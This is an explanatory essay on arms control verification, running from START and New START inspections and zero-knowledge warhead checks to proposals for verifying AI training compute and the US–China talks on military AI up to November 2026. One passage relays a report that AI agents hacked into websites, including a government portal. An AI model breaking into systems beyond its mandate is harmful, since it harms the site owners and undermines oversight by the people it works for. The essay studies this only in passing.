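An inspection was a spot check of the host's declarations. The host had already declared where its missiles were, and when the inspectors arrived, it declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew exposed its front section, with covers hiding the shape of the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors then counted the covered objects. The rules restricted even brief looks, and under one START procedure, at most two inspectors could look into an emptied launcher, for at most one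 minute.

A large cover might hide an extra warhead. START I documents published by the U.S. Department of Defense show how the two countries dealt with this problem so that inspectors could be confident about the number of warheads without seeing their design. The American hosts measured the cover on one of their submarine missiles to show inspectors that it sat exactly as it had in an earlier demonstration, which "indirectly confirmed" that the missile carried no more than eight re-entry vehicles. For the Russian SS-25, the Department recorded the cover's dimensions, including its length of 229 cm, and described plans for further measurements and seals.

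Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an American government record, shows that by October of the treaty's second year the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12. These were enough to make large-scale cheating risky. If a state secretly put two extra warheads on each of 30 of its 300 missiles, it would be about 4 per cent over the limit. A rival that opened ten missiles a year at random would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30 within a year, and an 88 per cent chance within two. With only three overloaded missiles, the chance within a year would be about 10 per cent, but a violation that small would hardly matter.

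Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, made a similar argument to the Senate. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, he says each side would know the other had a good chance of finding discrepancies between declarations and reality. Critics thought the treaty was too weak. Heritage Foundation's *New START* points out that START I had twelve types of inspections and exhibitions, plus permanent monitoring at factories that assembled mobile missiles, and that the new treaty left most of this out. The critics had a point about undeclared missiles, since random checks of declared missiles can't find them.

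### What ended in February 2026

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

The inspection procedures had not changed since 2010, but war had made whatever they revealed more dangerous to Russia, which is the security side of the transparency–security trade-off. Putin may also have wanted leverage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he made ending American support for Ukraine a condition for returning to the treaty, and wanted France and Britain to join any future talks.

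Russia stopped sharing data, notifications and information from missile tests, and the United States responded in kind. Both said they would still observe the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. That finding came from national technical means, so American intelligence could evidently still make a useful estimate, but the United States could no longer ask to open a missile and check.

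In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" the same day. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main objection in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026): a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China's arsenal was growing without limits. The Kremlin ruled out an informal extension, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

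The United States and Russia can now put stored warheads back on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could at most double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, but could more realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months. It could load bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Most of this would not change the number of launchers, so satellites would have the same difficulty counting warheads as in 1972.

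On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Biological weapons, the hard case

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. It allows work on dangerous organisms for peaceful and protective purposes. The same laboratory or fermenter may therefore be legal or illegal, depending on how its owner intends to use it.

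Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme too, until he visited American sites in 1991. The convention's lack of inspections made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat and for people like Alibek to think that cheating was justified.

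From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not give confidence that countries were complying, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Drug companies wanted to protect their microbial strains and production methods. The American government also had biodefence projects, some of them secret. Inspectors might have mistaken these for weapons work or learned from them which diseases the country was least prepared for.

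The 2001 decision had a precedent in 1991, when the United States opposed stronger monitoring even though it had just learned how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. Its primary reason was to protect its biodefence programme, according to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite. The United States also had reason to doubt that inspections would work, because a small group can grow a dangerous organism in an ordinary laboratory and quickly destroy the evidence. In the bargaining model's terms, the inspections would have exposed a great deal without making detection likely enough to deter cheating.

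### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at its ships. Similar rules applied to aircraft flying near ships. The agreement did not limit what either navy could build or deploy.

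Inspectors were unnecessary because a crew could see when the other navy pointed a gun at them. The crew could take photographs, and their navy could complain through the naval attachés. Officers from both navies also met every year to review the incidents. Complaints revealed little because they described what the other navy had done in plain view.

The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s, partly because naval officers on both sides wanted to avoid being rammed. It did not settle political disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. It also did little about submerged submarines, whose behaviour is much harder to observe.

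### Which case each use of AI resembles

Networks for tracking submarines are most like the launchers and radars limited in 1972, because their hardware takes years to install. But satellites can't observe the seabed, and better software could make the same sensors far more effective. A limit on sensors alone could therefore repeat the mistake of SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not the extra warheads that made each one more dangerous.

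New START is the nearest model for AI in nuclear launch systems, since there are few sites and inspectors would want to confirm only one fact about each, whether a human must approve a launch. Inspectors can count warheads even under covers, but that fact depends on software and procedures, which the host could change an hour after the inspectors left. Because a nuclear command post protects a country's leaders in war, inspections would also expose the kind of secret that Saddam was most anxious to keep in Iraq.

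Decision-support software most resembles biological research, because armed forces and companies use nearly the same tools and both have secrets to protect. The software may be even harder to limit. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, before it signed the convention, and few armed forces would give up planning software as readily. Scientists could test tissue from the victims at Sverdlovsk for anthrax, but a commander's use of a language model might leave no trace an outsider could find.

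Rules like those of 1972 suit autonomous ships and aircraft, because a crew can see whether an uncrewed craft keeps its distance or points a weapon at them. But while a captain who broke the rules made one mistake at a time and could be disciplined, faulty software might make the same mistake on every vessel in a fleet before the navies held their annual meeting. Limits on the number of autonomous weapons would face the same problem as interwar efforts to limit aircraft, because factories that make civilian drones can also make military ones.

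A promise not to attack nuclear command networks with AI-run cyber operations would also be a conduct rule. Ships in the Black Sea could be identified by their flags, but the victim of a cyber intrusion may not know who broke in, or whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. A ban on the tools themselves would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, except that the workshops would be even smaller and harder to find.

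The closest comparison for the largest AI models is nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on producing this material would be easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production requires a few large plants while bomb-making is quick and easy to disguise. Training a leading model is also conspicuous, while adapting it for military use is hard to detect. But a state can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas each bomb uses up some of the nuclear material.

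## Tests of ways to check compliance without seeing secrets

Inspectors under New START counted covered objects on the front of a missile without looking inside to confirm that each was a warhead. This was enough because the treaty limited only deployed weapons. A treaty on stored or dismantled warheads would need that confirmation, since a sealed container in a storehouse might hold anything. But a measurement that proved the container held a warhead could also reveal the warhead's design. Scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their tests are a useful guide to how a state might prove something about secret software.

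### A green light or a red one

An information barrier takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Plutonium, for example, gives off gamma rays whose energies reveal which isotopes (variants of the element) it contains. States may keep the exact mix in their warheads secret, so a barrier can check only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10 to 1, samples with ratios of 12 to 1 and 16 to 1 would both turn on a green light, and the inspector could not tell them apart.

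Britain and Norway began building such a device in 2007, the first time a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons had worked together on this kind of research. They tested it in a fictional scenario (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) in which the nuclear-armed "Kingdom of Torland" had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and the "Republic of Luvania" sent inspectors to watch it dismantle one. In the June 2009 exercise, Norway played Torland, Britain played Luvania, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

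Torland's guards took the inspectors' phones and watches, escorted them everywhere and gave them numbered notepads, which the guards later collected and read. The inspectors added glitter in adhesive to the container seals and photographed its random pattern so they would notice if anyone replaced a seal. Each country had built a prototype of the information barrier from a joint design, and both worked.

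A later version of the device measured real plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, on samples of hundreds of grams, and further tests in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. The two governments still called the device a research tool and expected many difficulties in using it for a real inspection.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

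The host has to be sure that the device reveals nothing except the coloured light, and the inspectors have to be sure that the light reflects what is in the container. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) calls the first task certification and the second authentication. They are hard to combine because the host may fear a hidden recorder in a device the inspectors bring, while the inspectors may fear that a device the host supplies will show a green light whatever is in the container. In the 2009 exercise the host supplied all the equipment for the sensitive area, and the inspectors did not authenticate it.

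Britain and Norway tried to reduce this problem by designing the device jointly and building it from ordinary parts that are easy to examine. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module, and can then examine modules thoroughly for alterations. After the measurement, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data. Suppose the host offers ten identical devices and has altered one. If the inspectors pick one at random to use and dismantle the other nine, the altered device goes unexamined one time in ten. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors will always dismantle at least one of them. But they must also be able to recognise an alteration, which is difficult with complex electronics.

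The inspectors also need to understand the place where they use the device. Britain hosted a second exercise in December 2010 at a site belonging to its Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the host refused, for security reasons, to provide building plans or explain how the containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge how well the seals would work or whether the host could fake a reading. They left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement process.

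Britain and the United States held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. It showed that participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Britain, Norway and the United States are allies, and officials from rival states would have much more reason to suspect each other. Students from Russia and Egypt joined later British–Norwegian exercises, but they had no real warheads to protect.

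Even a completely reliable green light would show only that a container held plutonium of the right kind, which might not be in a warhead. Glaser and his colleagues call this kind of check the attribute approach. A template approach instead compares the whole object with a reference warhead. It can detect a partly emptied warhead or one of a different type, but it needs a much more detailed measurement, so a leak would do more harm.

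### A proof that never records the secret

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this danger because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented such proofs for mathematical statements, and Glaser and colleagues use an example to explain how one could work with physical objects. Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob now counts 653 marbles in both buckets, he can be confident that the bags held the same number, but he doesn't know whether that number was 40 or 400.

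In 2014 the three scientists published a version for warheads, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, in the journal *Nature*. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, called a preload, that makes up for the neutrons the warhead will block.

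Suppose each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the beam. A real warhead lets 300 through at one position, so the host preloads that detector with a count of 700.

| Detector | Preload | Real warhead adds | Reading | Fake adds | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 300 | 850 |

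With a real warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 at every position, which anyone could have predicted. The detectors never record an image of the design, so neither side has to hide one.

Real counts vary randomly, and this variation must not reveal anything either. A neutron count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, only the 300 neutrons from the beam would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw many readings could infer the 300 from this smaller variation. The host therefore has to create the preload with neutrons as well, so that it also varies randomly and the total varies as much as any other count averaging 1,000.

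A dishonest host could try to preload a detector to suit a fake. In the example, a preload of 550 at the first detector would make the fake read 1,000. To guard against this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared everything, then chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be real. If the host has prepared one set for the reference warhead and another for the fake, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of swapping the sets, which would make the readings uneven. In slides from 2015, Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. If the rounds are independent, the figure after five is about 97 per cent.

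Testing more objects at once makes each round more informative. With ten objects and ten sets of detectors, a single fake would be paired with the set prepared for it only one time in ten. If a wrong pairing had a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the host would get away with cheating 19 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1).

### The laboratory test

Physicists tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in 2016. They used a pattern of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and hid it under an aluminium hood. A row of seven glass tubes, filled with gel and tiny superheated droplets, stood behind it. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the tubes record the count without electronics that either side could tamper with. A full reading was about 1,200 bubbles.

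When the object matched the reference, the seven readings differed no more than random variation would explain. A matching object would produce readings at least that uneven about 47 per cent of the time. The physicists then tested four fakes. They made each one by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube, removing one, or replacing one with aluminium. The first three gave readings so uneven that chance could not plausibly explain them.

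The fourth fake was much harder to detect, because a matching object would produce readings that uneven 1.3 per cent of the time. If the two sides had agreed to reject an object only when this probability was below 1 per cent, the fake would have passed. A threshold of 5 per cent would have caught it, but would also reject one genuine object in 20. Longer or repeated measurements would make this choice easier, but would require more time with each warhead.

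The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no uranium or plutonium, so it confirmed the principle but did not show that the method would work on a real weapon. Princeton University (2016) lists the main questions that remained. The parties would need a way to obtain a reference warhead and confirm that it is genuine, and to store the preloaded detectors so that the inspector trusts them and the host's secrets stay safe. They would also have to show that they could safely fire neutrons at real warheads.

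Confirming that the reference warhead is real is the most serious of these problems. A panel of specialists at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 design, and Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the objects could match one another and still be empty containers. An inspector could choose a reference from a missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy. But someone would then have to guard that warhead continuously, and the inspector would be relying on its origin, which neutron measurements cannot confirm.

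Marleau and colleagues thought the inspector's late choice was one of the most valuable parts of the design and could be useful with other kinds of detector. They listed intolerance of faults among the design's weaknesses. The method protects the secret only if the object and the preload match. If an honest host placed a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the uneven reading could reveal part of its shape.

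*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) describes an alternative to the Princeton method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT method examines both an object's shape and its isotopes, and scrambles the result physically instead of relying on electronics or software.

### Checking large AI computing sites

A company or government with a leading AI model has a similar problem. It might want to prove that it trained the model within agreed limits, but the proof could expose the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A rival that obtained the weights could run the model.

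*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, examines how states could check AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It divides the task into confirming four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that no large undeclared work took place at known sites, and that there are no large hidden sites. A cheater would choose whichever check was easiest to get past, so if three checks each had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 20 per cent chance, the whole system would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching the cheater.

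Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

| Layer | What it would examine | What would stay hidden | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model each chip used | The code, data and model themselves | Basic features on sale; complete, secure records only designs |
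| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The raw data, if the analysis takes place in a secure device | Mostly designs; the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Most details of the work | Sensors look feasible; analysis unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Matters outside the agreed scope | Could start soon |
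| Interviews | Answers from staff | Matters outside the agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything agencies can collect | Only what the host can protect | Already in use |

The first layer requires secure boot, a chip feature that allows only approved system software to run and can therefore make the chip keep a record of its work. It would also benefit from Confidential Computing, which lets two parties use each other's data without seeing it. Each party encrypts its data so that only a program both have approved in advance can read it. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which may be only a pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined. The pilot is a working prototype of one part of the layer, but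 everyone involved wanted it to succeed.

Current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's comparable security technologies. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chips' insecurity and the cost of replacing them are the main argument for taps and sensors, which states could add to existing chips and design mainly for security.

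Physical sensors would help check a site's account of how it used its chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can do 900,000 chip-days of work in 90 days. Its owner declares a training run of 500,000 chip-days, a public chatbot that used 310,000, and 50,000 lost to repairs and idle time. Power readings suggest that the chips were busy for the other 40,000 chip-days. If the smallest forbidden training run takes 200,000 chip-days, this undeclared work is far too small to be one. But if better algorithms reduce that minimum to 30,000, it could be a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

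The checker would also need to confirm that the declared 500,000 chip-days went into the declared model. It could do this by repeating random segments of the training and comparing the results. If the owner had misreported 5 per cent of the segments, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. The check would catch the owner only if repeating that segment gave a visibly different result, and researchers still lack complete tests for fake records made to look genuine.

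The repeated work would take place on a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the checker would supply and guard, while the host would control everything that left the building. This division is a sensible response to the problem Britain and Norway faced, because each side directly guards against what it fears. But a computing cluster is much harder to examine than a battery-powered box with two lights.

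The layers that rely on people are simpler. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If 50 people had to know about a violation, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. If only five had to know, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed. A state can also frighten its staff into silence, so 2 per cent might be far too high in the cases that matter most.

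In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also cover the location of AI chips. They think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a state could spread its training across many small sites. However, inspectors would first have to find the chips companies had already sold.

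One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas chips that answer questions send out only text. For a model with 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one complete set of values takes up 200 gigabytes, roughly 30 million times as much as a 1,000-word answer, which takes up about 6 kilobytes. A slow connection could therefore let the chips run a chatbot but make large-scale training impractical, without the inspector needing to see the code. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit would not restrict what a model could do by computing for longer on each answer, and new training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

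Both studies conclude that the more technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024, however, that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor for existing chips in less than two years. They also argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. This works for detection, but it gives up much of the secrecy that the technology would protect. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, a deal collapses if inspections good enough to deter cheating shift too much power to the inspecting state. Most of the methods that rivals could use soonest expose more or detect less reliably, so an agreement that depended on better methods would have to wait until they were ready. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for independent experts to try to defeat the designs before states rely on them.

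### What these checks leave out

Most military uses that worry nuclear strategists do not need thousands of chips for several months. Suppose a navy uses eight chips for two weeks to train a program to recognise submarine sounds. That is 112 chip-days, or about 0.01 per cent of the 900,000 available at the site in the earlier example. This amount would fall within the margin of error, and the navy could just as well do the work in an ordinary office. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Once trained, the program may run on a single processor inside a drone or sonar buoy, far from any monitored site.

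A military can also put a large model to a forbidden use even if its training followed every rule. An inspector might confirm that a company trained a general-purpose model within the agreed limit and that the model passed its safety tests. An officer could later use a copy to choose targets or to advise on a nuclear alert. The inspector's findings would still be accurate, but they would not reveal the violation because they cover only how the company trained the model and how it behaved in tests.

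Monitoring a model's use is harder than monitoring its training. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and network taps might confirm that a model stays encrypted and runs only on known chips. For a military model, this would mean fitting command computers with monitoring equipment that a rival had helped to design. Few armed forces would accept such equipment, since a fault or hidden function in it could disable the computers in a war. The method also can't recover a model that anyone can already download.

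The template approach for warheads might also work for nuclear warning or launch software, because computers can compare files exactly. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unpredictable file from its code. An inspector could confirm that two command posts ran identical software without reading any of it. But matching codes would not show that the software waits for a human decision, so, as with the reference warhead, somebody whom both sides trusted would have to examine the reference copy. That person would learn how the system works and perhaps how to disable it.

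### Sealed records of human decisions

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed sealed records that a state could use to prove, after a particular attack, that a person had authorised it. This would be an alternative to inspecting the software.

A hash could provide the seal. When an operator approved an attack, the control station would save what the operator saw, the order and the time. It would then calculate a hash of this record and send only the hash to an independent body, while the armed force kept the record. If another state later questioned the attack, the independent body could ask for the record and recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the station sent the hash. Until then, outsiders would learn almost nothing except when the hash arrived. The armed force could hide even the pace of its operations by sending hashes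 in batches at fixed times.

This would make it hard to claim falsely, after an attack had gone wrong, that a person had made the decision. It could also help calm a crisis. If a drone fired on a border patrol, its owner could show that an officer had mistaken the patrol for smugglers and that the attack was not the start of an invasion.

The seal protects a record from later changes, but it can't prove that the record was true when the station made it. A station could record an approval that no person had given. A digital signature from the officer would help, but it would show only that someone had used the officer's key. Investigators would also need to know that an attack had happened before they could ask for its record. Satellites or witnesses could reveal a missile strike, but many cyberattacks leave less evidence.

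A genuine approval might also mean little. An officer who has five seconds to accept each recommendation, and accepts every one, has still formally authorised each attack. This matters because people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers after advice from software. The record could include how long the officer had and what was on the screen, which would let investigators judge whether the officer had really made a decision. But those details would also reveal the force's tactics and the quality of its sensors. The station could seal each part of the record separately so that the state could disclose the time and the approval without the images, though investigators would then know less about what the officer had understood.

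Sealed records are therefore most useful after limited incidents, when both governments can still investigate and have a reason to avoid a wider war. They would do little to prevent an automated nuclear launch, because the proof that no human had approved it would come only after the missiles had left.

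## The diplomatic record from 2023 to November 2026

Governments have begun to promise that people will stay in control of military AI, but none of these promises so far includes an agreed way to check compliance, such as sealed records or inspections.

| Step | Who joined | What they promised | What they must disclose | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing and senior oversight of military AI | Whatever information they think appropriate | No |
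| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | No |
| UN resolutions, 2025 | 118 states on nuclear command, 167 on military AI | Nothing binding | Nothing | No |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | 20 principles for military AI | Oversight arrangements, unless security forbids it | No |
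| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Regular talks, and a line for warnings about serious incidents | Not yet public | Only if the other side notices the incident |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | A human role in launching major military operations | Nothing announced | No |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | United States, China and Russia | Talks on reducing nuclear risks | Nothing | Only whether the talks happen |
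| Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | Parties to a UN weapons convention | To develop an instrument within two years | Undecided | Undecided |

### Washington and Beijing before 2026

In November 2023 the United States and China recognised a need for official talks on AI. Their representatives met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Diplomats therefore ran the talks, rather than the armed forces that would use the technology.

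In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, not the software that reports an attack or recommends a response. A president who had four minutes to approve a launch, based on a warning from a faulty program, would still meet its terms. The statement also does not require either government to describe its command system or tell the other about changes to it.

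The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches may need little enforcement. Letting software launch nuclear weapons resembles the first version of the game of learning, in which a state hurts itself if it is the only one to field a dangerous system. A government that sees it this way will keep humans in control out of self-interest. But such a government gave up nothing by making the promise, so the promise does not show what it would do if it came to fear losing its submarines and missiles. Horowitz expects frightened states to be the most tempted to automate, and the Lima statement gives neither side a way to detect whether the other has done so.

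According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped run it ended with the change of American president in 2025. The two governments thus lost the official forum where they could have asked each other what "human control" meant in practice.

### A channel for AI incidents

Official contact on AI resumed in May 2026, when President Trump visited China and agreed with Xi that their governments should hold talks on the subject. Unofficial contact had never stopped. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant named Edelman says these talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thinks the wider political relationship has always been one of the main obstacles, whatever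 the experts say to one another.

In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the US Treasury would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

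The channel is a confidence-building measure. In a speech that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This agenda is closer to the concerns of AI companies than those of nuclear planners.

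Neither government has published rules for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. Daily Sabah, in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, expected the presidents to work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention the channel.

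The content of a warning affects whether it is believed. Daily Sabah reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) from the American company OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If such an agent broke into a Chinese military network, Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered an attack. But a bare denial would do little to reassure Beijing, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same. Fearon describes this problem as one of incentives to misrepresent.

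A warning would be more believable if it included something a real attacker would not share, such as the technical details the victim needs to shut the agent out. But those details might reveal a weakness that American intelligence agencies wanted to keep using. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on how much a warning must contain, because during an incident each would be tempted to say as little as possible.

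A state can sometimes discover that its rival failed to warn it of an intrusion, because it may find the intruder itself. It could not discover an accident inside its rival's systems this way. If Chinese warning software reported an American missile that did not exist, and an officer dismissed the alarm, the United States would probably never find out. Both sides could learn most from accidents like this, but a government would be very reluctant to admit to them.

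### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". It also quotes a broader version, that humans should always be involved in any military decision the technology makes.

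These two versions would have very different effects. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign on Monday, and software then chooses 500 targets during the week without human approval. The campaign would satisfy the narrower version, because a human was involved in launching it, but each of the 500 choices would violate the broader one. The broader version can't be meant literally, though, because warships have long carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles when a sailor would be too slow. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and a person who only pressed a button when the software prompted them would arguably be involved.

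China's account is more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should co-ordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It presents this as a call by Xi, not an agreement between the two men, and does not mention military operations.

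This omission is only weak evidence that Bessent exaggerated. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's summary also left out the trade truce, rare earths, chip controls and detained Americans, all of which were important to the relationship. Xi had also called for human control of AI earlier in the year, so he may well have been willing to apply the idea to military operations. But since China has not publicly accepted Bessent's wording, it could later say it had promised something else.

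The governments could agree on a written text when they wanted one. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions. Xinhua's version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of which mentions AI. In one, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, has therefore not joined even the unwritten understanding on major military operations.

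The promised nuclear talks may also be slow to reach AI. With New START gone, Washington wants any replacement to include China. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Talks about keeping humans in command could in principle go ahead without settling this dispute, because they would not depend on the number of warheads.

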